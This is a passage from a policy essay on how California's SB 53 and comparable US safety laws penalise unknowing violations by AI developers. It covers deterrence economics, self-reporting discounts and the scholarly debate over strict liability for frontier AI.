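- With the second reader, the company pays $2,000 for the reader and an average of $5,200 for checks that it would otherwise have missed, a total of $7,200.
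- If the maximum penalty is $100,000, going without the reader costs only $1,000.

The company hires the reader under the enacted maximum penalty but not under the July draft's. If the law penalised only knowing violations and excused sincere misreadings, the company would have no reason to hire a reader. So a no-fault penalty can prevent honest mistakes, even though people aren't thinking about the penalty when they make them.

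Higher penalties for repeat violations can also help. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each later violation. Even if the state penalises only defects, this raises the average cost of releasing an unchecked model to $300,000, so a developer that had already been caught once would start checking. According to Polinsky and Shavell, charging repeat offenders more makes sense only if the ordinary penalty deters too little, as it does in this example.

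### Damage that a company cannot pay for

A liability rule can't make a company pay more than it has. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. In his accident example, a person with only 50 to lose treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 50. Moderate care costs 3 but reduces what that person can expect to pay by only 2.5, so the person takes no care.

The problem could be severe for AI developers. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $100 billion catastrophe. If it pays only when the catastrophe happens, it can lose at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, so it has a financial reason to take the danger only one-twentieth as seriously as it should.

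Penalising the risk avoids most of this problem. If a violation adds one chance in 10,000 of the catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the formula gives a penalty of $20 million, which the developer can pay. Polinsky and Shavell list this among the advantages of penalising a dangerous act instead of waiting for harm. It is a strong economic reason to penalise a violation that happened to hurt nobody, whether or not the company committed it knowingly. But a law that caps penalties at $1 million provides only a small part of this advantage.

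### Penalties and revenue

For a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than a day's revenue. The biggest developers earn far more, and one with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Polinsky and Shavell observed in 2005 that fines on corporations for health and safety violations were often "minuscule in relation to corporate assets". They cite a 1989 study by Mark Cohen, which found that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm the companies caused. His figure excludes restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the companies' total payments may have been much closer to the harm. The study is also too old to be strong evidence about AI developers.

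A penalty that is tiny compared with a developer's revenue can still lead it to take a precaution, if the precaution costs less than the penalty. A developer that can avoid an average penalty of $500,000 by spending $260,000 saves money whether its revenue is $500 million or $20 billion.

Revenue matters because it affects that cost. If the check delays a release by a week, the developer loses some sales and may lose customers to a competitor. Suppose that the delay costs 1% of a week's revenue:

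| Annual revenue | Cost of the delay | Total cost of checking | Penalty for not checking must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | About $96,000 | About $356,000 | About $712,000 |
| $20 billion | About $3.8 million | About $4.1 million | About $8.2 million |

A $1 million maximum would persuade the smaller company to check but not the larger one. This difference is a better argument for linking penalties to revenue, as the EU does, than the complaint that rich companies won't notice a small fine. For the same reason, American caps will become less effective as developers grow, unless legislators raise them.

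### Mistakes by courts and excessive caution

A penalty can also be too high. If the person in Shavell's accident example had to pay 200 for a loss of 100, high care would become the cheapest choice, with an average cost of 22 compared with 23 for moderate care. The person would then spend an extra 3 on care to reduce the average loss by 2. An AI developer in that position might run tests that were not worth their cost, or hold back a useful model.

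Given the figures above, a $1 million cap is unlikely to cause that problem for dangerous releases, because they could do more than $1 million of harm. But it could cause the problem for paperwork violations. A report that is a day late may do almost no harm, so the formula gives a penalty close to zero, but California allows up to $1 million. If developers expected courts to impose penalties near that maximum, they might spend more on lawyers and deadline checks than filing on time is worth. The July draft's $10,000 cap for harmless unknowing violations was closer to the penalty the formula gives.

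Polinsky and Shavell give another reason to keep penalties for minor breaches low. Someone who will break the law anyway should still have a reason to choose the less harmful way. A developer that expects to pay the maximum penalty for a trivial breach saves nothing by avoiding a dangerous one, unless the court would count the dangerous breach as a separate violation.

Court errors also weaken deterrence. This includes penalising innocent companies as well as letting off violators, because a company that may have to pay anyway gains less by obeying the law. Polinsky and Shavell subtract both error rates from one to calculate how much of a penalty's deterrent effect remains. If courts wrongly clear 10% of the violators that come before them and wrongly penalise 5% of the innocent, a penalty has 85% of its normal effect. The penalty for failing to check would then have to exceed about $612,000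 instead of $520,000.

Under a negligence rule, mistakes can have the opposite effect, because a company that isn't sure how a court will measure its care may do more than the standard requires as a margin of safety. Polinsky and Shavell say this can happen under fairly general conditions. It seems likely in AI safety, where nobody can be certain what a court will consider reasonable. Some of the extra care, such as duplicate paperwork, would be wasted, but some might make up for penalties that are otherwise too low.

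Companies can also misjudge the chance of being caught, and they base their decisions on the chance they believe they face. A developer that thinks the state detects only one missing check in ten would skip the check unless the penalty exceeded $2.6 million, even if the state actually detected one in two. An attorney general could correct that belief by bringing a few well-publicised cases.

### Reputation

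A developer may worry more about losing customers than about a penalty from the Attorney General. If it expects to lose $3 million of business whenever a defect comes to light, not checking costs it $300,000 on average, and it will check even without a penalty. In that case the law might do more good by exposing violations than by penalizing them. But customers may not notice a skipped test that caused no harm, so reputation probably protects least against violations that create only a risk.

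The liability rule can affect reputation too. *Social Norms and Legal Design* compares fault-based and strict offences when people care about their reputation and self-image. Fault-based offences tend to make better use of those concerns. One likely reason is that a finding of fault shows that a company was careless, whereas a strict penalty might have fallen on a careful company that was unlucky.

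This result is a reason for caution about strict penalties, but it doesn't rule them out. If assessing fault is not too costly, the paper favours a fault-based rule for fines where convictions would be rare, and strict liability otherwise. A court could also impose a no-fault penalty and state in its judgment whether the company had been careless. This would give customers the information they need, but the court would have to spend time assessing fault, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

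### Breaches that no check would find

Suppose that another 5% of models have a second kind of defect, which no existing check can find. With a $1 million penalty and a 50% chance of detection, these defects cost the developer an average of $25,000 per release. That average is the same whether or not the developer runs the check, so penalizing these defects gives it no extra reason to run it.

Here the penalty mostly moves money from the developer to the state. In their basic model, Polinsky and Shavell treat such a payment as costless to society because the state gains what the company loses. Actual cases also require lawyers and investigators, so society would end up slightly worse off if the penalty changed nothing.

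Even so, the penalty might lead the developer to cancel a release that was worth less than $25,000 to it, although few releases of frontier models can be worth so little. The developer might also look for a better check, since often a breach is undetectable only because nobody has yet paid for a way to detect it. A company that released 40 models and updates a year would pay an average of $1 million a year in penalties for these defects, so it would gain by developing a test for them that cost less than that. Similarly, a company that can't detect a fault in its supplier's software may be able to choose a more reliable supplier.

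A no-fault penalty changes a developer's conduct if the developer can take a precaution that costs less than it saves in penalties, such as having a second person read the safety plan. If no such precaution exists, the penalty discourages a few releases but otherwise only transfers money. If courts could reliably identify those cases, a law could excuse them without weakening anyone's precautions. But companies would then have a reason to describe every mistake as unavoidable, and courts would again have to judge how much care each company should have taken.

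## How older safety laws treat unknowing violations and reporting

Before AI, legislators already had to decide how to treat honest mistakes, such as when a stuck valve releases chemicals or a hospital loses a laptop full of patient records. American laws on pollution, health privacy, workplace safety and securities all allow civil penalties for at least some careless violations. They differ on whether to penalize blameless violations, and on whether danger should raise the penalty for a violator that didn't know it was breaking the law.

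Most of the amounts below are 2025 figures. Federal penalties normally rise with inflation every January, but a government shutdown stopped publication of the October 2025 price data. According to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, agencies will therefore keep using the 2025 levels.

### Water and air pollution

The Clean Water Act limits what factories, sewage works and other sites may discharge. Its civil penalty clause in the U.S. Code applies to "any person who violates" the listed provisions or a permit, and mentions no state of mind. A plant can owe a penalty for each day it exceeds its limit, even if the cause is a pump fault that nobody could have found. The maximum was $25,000 a day when Congress enacted it and is now $68,445, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

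Blame can still affect the size of the penalty. The court must consider the seriousness of the violation, the violator's history of violations, the money saved by not complying and any good-faith efforts to comply. The act also treats a single "operational upset" that breaches several pollution limits at once as one violation. California's SB 53 leaves open whether a single event that breaches several requirements counts as one violation or several.

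The act's criminal penalties depend on the violator's state of mind. A negligent violation carries a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day, up to a year in prison, or both. A knowing violation carries a fine of $5,000 to $50,000 a day, up to three years in prison, or both. "Knowing endangerment", which requires the offender to know that the violation puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, carries up to 15 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million for an organisation. California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have imposed its highest penalty even on a company that knew of the breach but not the danger.

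When the government prosecutes an individual for knowing endangerment, it can't attribute other people's knowledge to the defendant, but it can use evidence that the defendant "took affirmative steps to shield himself from relevant information". The limit on attributing knowledge doesn't apply to companies, so prosecutors can still argue that a company knows what its employees collectively know.

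Federal permit rules add a narrow defence for plants that exceed certain technology-based limits in exceptional circumstances beyond their reasonable control. The defence does not cover careless operation or poor maintenance. The plant must also notify the regulator within 24 hours of discovering the problem, or it loses the defence even if it was not at fault.

California's air-pollution law separates careless from blameless violations in its civil penalties too. The regional regulator for the Los Angeles area explains the scale in South Coast AQMD's *Enforcement*, with maximums that include inflation up to 2024:

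- Any violation carries up to $6,245 a day, whatever the violator knew.
- The maximum is $12,490 if the violator can't show that it was neither negligent nor acting intentionally.
- Negligently emitting a pollutant carries up to $31,225.
- Knowing about an illegal emission and failing to correct it within a reasonable time carries up to $49,960.
- Wilfully and intentionally emitting a pollutant carries up to $93,675.

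In the second tier, the violator has to prove that it was careful, so the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct what happened inside the company. According to Public.Law's *CA Health and Safety Code Section 42402*, this defence does not apply to violations of federally enforceable requirements at major pollution sources in districts with a fully approved federal permit programme. California can therefore impose the $12,490 maximum on a large refinery that was not at fault.

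Whether a company falls in the knowledge tier depends on what it does after it learns of the emission. A company that discovers a leak and stops it promptly stays in the negligence tier or below. In the skipped-test case, the developer withdrew its model soon after finding the danger, so a similar rule would treat it as negligent at worst. A developer that left the model on the market while its lawyers debated the plan's wording could move up a tier.

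Risk alone has a limited effect on the maximum penalty. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 42402.3* sets a higher maximum for certain emissions that create an unreasonable risk of death or great bodily injury, but only if the polluter acted wilfully or with reckless disregard for that risk. That maximum is now $624,500 for a corporation. Public.Law's *CA Health & Safety Code Section 42402.1* raises the maximum for negligence only if someone dies or suffers great bodily injury, so a careless emission that endangers a town but hurts nobody has the same daily maximum as one that endangers nobody.

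### Health privacy, workplaces and securities

HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, once barred any penalty for violators who did not know of the violation and would not have known "by exercising reasonable diligence", according to the old provision quoted in the Federal Register's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification Enforcement* (2006). For violations since February 2009, such violators are no longer exempt but fall into the lowest of four penalty tiers.

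HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) lists the current amounts:

| State of mind | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and would not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |

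Across the first three tiers, the minimum penalty rises about tenfold at each step, but the maximum stays the same. A regulator can therefore penalise a blameless violation heavily if it exposed thousands of patients, and must impose a substantial penalty for a reckless violation even if it exposed only one. The July draft of SB 53, by contrast, varied the maximums and set no minimums.

The eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* defines the middle tier, "reasonable cause", to include violations that the organisation knew about or should have known about, as long as it did not act with wilful neglect. Wilful neglect includes "reckless indifference" to the duty to comply. HIPAA therefore groups reckless violators with deliberate ones, and it can group a careless violator with one who knowingly broke a rule for an understandable reason.

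An organisation also avoids a penalty if it was not wilfully neglectful and corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it. This rule has no exclusion for dangerous violations, unlike the abandoned right to cure in SB 53's July draft.

A blameless hospital would probably pay less than the regulations suggest. They cap penalties for identical violations at $2,190,294 a year in all four tiers, but Health Data Management's *HHS cuts maximum civil monetary penalties for HIPAA violations* reports that the health department decided to apply lower caps in three of them. Before adjustment for inflation, the lower caps were $25,000 for violators that did not know of the violation, $100,000 for reasonable cause and $250,000 for corrected wilful neglect. The department described this policy as enforcement discretion, so it could change it.

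Workplace safety law comes closest to excusing violations that nobody could have discovered. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a violation is "serious" if it creates a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm, unless the employer did not know of it and could not have known with reasonable diligence. For other violations too, the commission that hears employers' appeals generally requires proof that the employer knew or could have known with reasonable diligence. An employer therefore normally owes no penalty if a machine guard fails without warning.

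An employer that should have noticed the missing guard can owe a penalty before anyone is hurt. Gilmore (2026), in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, puts the maximum at $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Inspectors start from a figure based on how severe the injury could be and how likely it is:

| Possible injury | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
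| High severity | $16,550 | $11,823 |
| Medium severity | $14,187 | $9,457 |
| Low severity | $11,823 | $7,093 |

This is one way to base the penalty for a careless violation on the danger it created, but such a simple scale can handle rare catastrophes badly. A small chance of death carries the same starting penalty as a larger chance of a much less serious injury. The largest starting penalty is only about 2.3 times the smallest, although expected harm can vary by far more. A regulator using such a scale for AI would need many more levels at the top.

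Securities law has three tiers of penalties. The U.S. Code's *Injunctions and prosecution of offenses* requires no particular state of mind for the lowest tier. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *SEC v. Smith*, first-tier penalties are available for all violations. However, some underlying rules require fault, so an innocent mistake is not always a violation. The second tier requires fraud, deceit, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement. The third also requires that the violation caused substantial losses to others or created a significant risk of them.

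For companies, the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) puts the maximum penalties for the three tiers at $118,225, $591,127 and $1,182,251. If the company's gross financial gain from the violation is higher, the court can impose a penalty up to that amount. A $10 million gain could therefore bring a $10 million penalty even in the lowest tier. Under SB 53, a developer that made the same amount by releasing a model early could owe at most $1 million for the violation.

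### How the five schemes fill the disputed cell

The table compares civil penalties for companies. The last column shows what happens when a violation is dangerous but has hurt nobody.

| Law | Blameless violation | Careless violation | Reckless or deliberate violation | Effect of risk without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | Up to $68,445 a day | Same, plus possible criminal punishment | Same, with heavier criminal punishment for knowing violations | Can increase the amount, but not the civil maximum |
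| California air-pollution law | Usually up to $6,245 a day | Up to $12,490, or $31,225 for an emission | Up to $93,675 for a wilful emission | Raises the maximum to $624,500 for certain wilful or reckless emissions |
| HIPAA | $145 to $73,011 | $1,461 to $73,011 | From $14,602 if corrected in time; up to $2,190,294 if not | No separate tier |
| Workplace safety law | Normally nothing | Up to $16,550 | Up to $165,514 if wilful | Helps decide whether the violation is serious, and the amount |
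| Securities law | Up to $118,225, if the rule requires no fault | Same | Up to $591,127 | Raises the maximum to $1,182,251, but only for reckless or deliberate violations |

Under all five laws, a violator that should have known about a violation can owe a civil penalty, although some securities rules require more than carelessness, and HIPAA lets the violator avoid the penalty by correcting the violation in time. This is fairly strong evidence that limiting penalties to knowing violations would be unusual, but weaker evidence that it would be wrong, since legislatures can repeat one another's mistakes.

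The laws offer less support for the July draft's other choice, multiplying the maximum penalty for an unknowing violation by ten if it created a material risk. California's air-pollution law and federal securities law have separate penalty tiers for violations that create risk, but those tiers apply only to reckless or deliberate violators. Workplace safety law does increase penalties for careless employers when the danger is greater, but only within a narrow range. The Clean Water Act and SB 53 as enacted each set one high maximum and let the court decide how much weight to give the danger.

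The laws also differ in whether the penalty grows with time. The Clean Water Act's maximum is about $479,000 for a careless discharge that lasts a week and about $2.05 million for one that lasts 30 days. This gives a company a reason to look for mistakes and end them quickly. SB 53 does not specify whether the penalty increases if a model in violation stays on the market for a second week.

### Why courts accept offences without fault

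American courts have upheld criminal convictions as well as civil penalties for unknowing breaches of safety laws. These crimes, known as public-welfare offences, typically involve food, drugs, dangerous chemicals and other products that can hurt many people who cannot protect themselves.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the company's shipments were mislabelled or adulterated, but Dotterweich had taken no personal part in them. The majority accepted that this could be hard on an innocent person. It reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the burden on people who could at least find out about a danger, rather than on helpless consumers.

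In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court explained why the same reasoning does not extend to ordinary crimes. Joseph Morissette went hunting on an Air Force bombing range, collected some rusting bomb casings and sold them for $84. He said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Court unanimously reversed his conviction because theft has traditionally required a guilty mind, and Congress's silence about intent was no reason to drop that requirement.

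Justice Robert Jackson's opinion distinguished public-welfare offences from other crimes. Many consist of neglecting a duty, which creates a danger whether or not anyone is hurt. The defendant can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society can reasonably expect of someone in that position. The penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does not seriously damage the defendant's reputation.

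In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court recognised a defence for managers who were powerless to prevent a violation, so the rule is not entirely strict. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him by letter, and found more when they returned. Park said he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine because the law required managers to seek out violations and prevent them.

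Later courts have been more reluctant to convict people without proof that they knew the relevant facts when the punishment was severe or the product was ordinary. *Staples v. United States* (1994) involved a rifle whose owner said he didn't know it could fire automatically. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew, partly because many Americans lawfully own guns and partly because he faced up to ten years in prison. In *United States v. Ahmad* (1996), a petrol station owner pumped thousands of gallons of petrol into the drains and said he had thought it was water. A federal appeals court overturned his convictions for knowing violations of the Clean Water Act because the jury instructions had not clearly said that jurors had to find he knew what he was discharging.

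A legislature can, however, make ordinary negligence punishable by prison if it states that standard clearly. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), another federal appeals court upheld a six-month sentence for a railway supervisor who was off duty when a contractor's digger hit an oil pipeline beside an Alaskan river. The court held that ordinary carelessness was enough under the Clean Water Act's negligence provision.

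SB 53's penalties fit Jackson's description fairly well. They are civil, so nobody risks prison. Companies train frontier models deliberately, knowing that the activity is regulated, and their customers and neighbours can't check the models' safety themselves. The argument for penalizing unknowing violations is weaker when no reasonable test would have revealed the model's behaviour, because more care would not have prevented the violation. *Park*'s defence suggests one way to handle such cases. The developer would have to show that it was powerless to prevent the violation, and the state would not have to prove carelessness.

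A $1 million maximum is also not small, and a finding that a company endangered the public could damage its reputation. These facts would matter more if California used the same rule for criminal punishment.

### Whether penalties silence reports

The people who discover a mistake often work for the company that made it. If reporting an honest mistake leads to a penalty, they may keep quiet, and other companies may then make the same mistake.

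In the skipped-test case, SB 53 probably didn't require the company to report its mistake. If the company told the Attorney General anyway, it would be admitting that it broke its framework and could owe up to $1 million. If the state would discover only one in ten such breaches on its own, staying silent would cost the company at most $100,000 on average.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how to solve this problem without weakening deterrence. If a company reports its own violation, the state charges it slightly less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent, which is just under $100,000 in the example. A company deciding how carefully to read its plan still expects a mistake to cost about $100,000, so its incentive to take care hardly changes. The state saves the cost of an investigation and learns about the danger sooner.

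A law can therefore combine a large penalty for an unknowing violation with a large discount for reporting it. The discount has to be large because the state finds few hidden breaches. If it found half of them, the company would face an expected penalty of $500,000 for staying silent, and it would report if the penalty after reporting were any lower.

The calculation assumes that the company has already found its mistake. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) considers how to make firms look for wrongdoing. A firm that must pay for every violation by its employees has a reason to monitor them, since monitoring prevents some violations. But monitoring also produces evidence of the violations it fails to prevent. If the state would never have obtained that evidence otherwise, the firm may pay less by monitoring less.

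A second invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a developer unknowingly breaks its plan in one release out of ten, and the state detects one breach in ten. An internal audit costs $20,000 per release and finds every breach, but only after the model is released.

| Policy | Average cost without an audit | Average cost with an audit and a report |
|---|---|---|
| Full $1 million penalty for reported breaches | $10,000 | $120,000 |
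| $100,000 penalty for reported breaches | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| No penalty for reported breaches | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The developer doesn't audit under any of these policies. An undiscovered breach costs it so little that even complete immunity doesn't make an audit worth the cost. A separate penalty for failing to audit can change that. If reported breaches cost $100,000 and the state catches half of the missed audits, a penalty above $40,000 per missed audit is enough.

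Arlen and Kraakman favour combining a basic penalty for any violation, even if the firm did everything right, with a further penalty if it failed to monitor, report or cooperate. They also examine rules that would keep the results of an internal investigation out of court. Such rules make it safer for a firm to investigate itself, but they can also deprive the state of evidence against a firm that found a danger and did nothing.

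Their main concern is misconduct such as fraud, where employees know what they are doing. Monitoring deters some fraudsters, but it won't deter someone who has sincerely misread a safety plan. A duty to check is still useful for such mistakes because monitoring can catch them before release.

If penalties were limited to knowing violations, a developer could report an honest mistake without being penalized, and staying silent after discovering one would become riskier. But developers would also have little reason to look for mistakes.

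### Immunity for pilots and discounts for polluters

Aviation regulators have tried to get honest reports while keeping their power to punish. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's.

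The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details and shares the lessons with the industry.

The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their violations, under four main conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. And the person must send NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have become aware of it. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred.

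"Inadvertent" is narrower than "unintended". In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), an airline captain had unintentionally landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming. A federal appeals court denied him immunity because the crew had recklessly failed to use navigation aids that would have revealed the error. A similar rule for AI would protect the team that misread its plan, but probably not the team leader who suspected that the plan required a test and released the model without asking.

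Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can avoid a civil penalty for an inadvertent violation if it reports the violation before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and puts a lasting fix in place. The programme is a closer model for AI developers than the immunity for individual pilots.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, under a policy it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000. The policy divides each penalty into the money the company saved by breaking the law and an amount that reflects the gravity of the violation. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, the EPA can waive the gravity part. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The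 EPA can still collect the money saved, so a company can't keep the profit from a violation by reporting it.

The policy excludes repeat violations and violations the company found through legally required monitoring. It also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. The exclusion for danger removes the discount from many of the cases where an early report would be most useful. A developer that had just discovered it was distributing a dangerous model would have reason to fear that it didn't qualify.

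### Evidence on self-reporting

Danish air traffic controllers told politicians that they were not reporting near misses because they feared punishment and newspaper coverage. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected most of the people who filed them from penalties. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004).

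The rise from 15 to 980 reports is large enough to suggest that fear had kept controllers from reporting many incidents. Some of the increase must reflect the new duty to report, the publicity and the promise of confidentiality, so it doesn't measure the effect of immunity alone. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer. The protection went to individual controllers who could have lost their livelihoods, and a large company deciding whether to risk $1 million may respond differently.

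Studies of the EPA's policy are less encouraging about what companies choose to report. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies had disclosed with those that the EPA's ordinary enforcement had found. The disclosed violations were more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. Companies may simply have had more paperwork violations to find, but they may also have kept quiet about the expensive ones. The data can't settle this because they don't include violations that companies found but didn't disclose.

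Enforcement seems to make discounts for disclosure work better. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) analysed which American facilities used the EPA's policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between facilities could explain some of the pattern. The pattern still fits the theory, because a company that doesn't expect to be caught has little to gain from a discount.

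It is less clear whether disclosure leads to better behaviour. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, which could make their compliance look better than it was, but the improvement in environmental performance is harder to explain by fewer inspections. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found no significant long-term effect of environmental audits on Michigan manufacturers' compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

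Research on price-fixing estimates the effects of leniency more precisely. In 1993, the U.S. Justice Department strengthened its promise to spare the first cartel member to confess. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of cartel cases and estimated that the change increased the detection rate by 62% and reduced the formation of new cartels by 59%. Both figures depend on a mathematical model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Cartel members also know they are breaking the law and race to confess before their partners do. A developer that made an honest mistake on its own isn't under that pressure, unless an employee might report it first.

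A hospital study is closer to the problem of honest error. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical mistakes and offering compensation when its care had been unreasonable. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after the change, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and other changes in Michigan may have contributed. Still, it suggests that admitting mistakes need not lead to a surge in claims, even if the organisation still pays for carelessness.

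None of these studies compares penalties that apply regardless of knowledge with penalties that require it. They support discounts for disclosure more strongly than excusing every violation that nobody noticed.

### Adapting these rules to a few AI developers

Aviation safety reports are useful partly because there are so many. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so NASA can find patterns in their reports and make them anonymous by removing names. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of an incident might identify the company even without its name. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, which keeps them from newspapers but does not stop the Attorney General from using them. Confidentiality would not make developers more candid without a clear rule on how the Attorney General may use the reports.

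Reports of near misses are also more valuable where disasters are rare. An aviation regulator can learn from crashes if reporting fails, but if an AI model could contribute to a mass killing, the first accident may be the event the law was supposed to prevent. That is a good reason to reward reports of dangerous mistakes, and it makes the EPA's exclusion for imminent danger a poor fit for AI. Full immunity would be hard to defend when a company has carelessly endangered thousands of people, but partly reducing the penalty would still make reporting cost less than staying silent.

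Waiving the penalty only once every five years might also suit pilots better than developers. A company that releases dozens of models and updates a year could use up its immunity on a trivial error and then have a reason to hide a serious one. It would be better to apply the limit only to repeats of similar mistakes, as the EPA's policy broadly does, because repeating an error after reporting it suggests that the company didn't fix the cause.

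Time limits are easier to carry over to AI laws, but 10, 21 or 30 days is a long time for a dangerous model to stay available. A law could give developers a few weeks to report a missed document but only a day or two to withdraw a model that might help someone build a weapon. California's air-pollution law similarly allows a "reasonable" time to correct an emission, which a court can shorten when the danger is greater. Daily penalties after discovery would reinforce these deadlines.

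The air-pollution law also requires courts to consider "the unproven or innovative nature of the control equipment" when they set a penalty. This provision suits AI unusually well because the science of AI safety is immature, and a developer that carefully tries a new safeguard may fail in a way that a developer using an old one would not. A court could reduce the penalty when a new safeguard fails without excusing a company that ignored a method everyone else knew to be better.

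The inspection system is the hardest part to copy. The EPA's penalty discounts work alongside inspectors who can enter a plant and take samples, while a state attorney general has no equivalent routine for examining a model. If developers expect the state to miss nearly all violations, even a 90% discount may lead them to report only late paperwork. Illinois's annual outside audits could raise the chance of detection if auditors check the test logs as well as the company's account of them.

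Protecting employees can also encourage reporting. An engineer who discovers a skipped test may fear being blamed, especially if they helped write the misleading plan. A developer could promise not to punish staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes, and a legislature could require that promise. The company, not the engineer who reported the skipped test, would still owe a penalty for the release.

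## What legal scholars argue about strict liability and fault

Legal scholars disagree about strict liability, which would make an AI developer pay when its model hurts someone even if the developer was careful. The debate is mostly about tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, and much less about penalties paid to the state. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three ways to make developers safer. Regulators can require precautions in advance, the state can penalise companies that don't take them, and courts can make companies pay for injuries. An argument for strict liability for damages may not justify strict liability for penalties, because a company can owe a penalty without having injured anyone.

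### Weil and abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay if the rubble hits a passer-by, even if it took every reasonable precaution, and so does someone whose pet tiger bites a neighbour. Courts impose strict liability in such cases because they regard the activity as "abnormally dangerous". Under the American Law Institute's latest restatement of the rule, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Driving is also dangerous, but because it is so common, drivers normally pay only if they were careless.

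In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands, as they do to blasting and keeping tigers. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts in AI cases to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests and installed the standard safeguards, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

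That would be a serious gap if the standard safeguards don't work well. Weil points out that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer could follow every established practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might be to wait until the science improves. A developer that has to pay for the harm even if it followed every established practice has a financial reason to consider waiting.

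Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds that strict liability works even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to judge the danger before writing safety rules, whereas under strict liability a developer pays a lot only if the danger proves real. The article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* also argues for treating AI as abnormally dangerous, partly because its creators admit they don't know what it can do.

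Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that courts can treat the decision to release a product as negligent in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket anywhere they can't avoid creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks courts ignore a driver's choice of an SUV because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Society has not accepted the release of AI models that may do serious harm in ways their developers can't predict.

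He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is only modest evidence, because courts have barely begun to hear such cases and, as Ramakrishnan notes, Character.AI and Google have agreed to settle several of the early ones.

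Weil's point about disagreement partly holds despite this reply. A jury deciding whether a release was reasonable would have to weigh the model's benefits against risks that experts estimate very differently. Under strict liability, the jury would only have to decide whether the model caused the injury.

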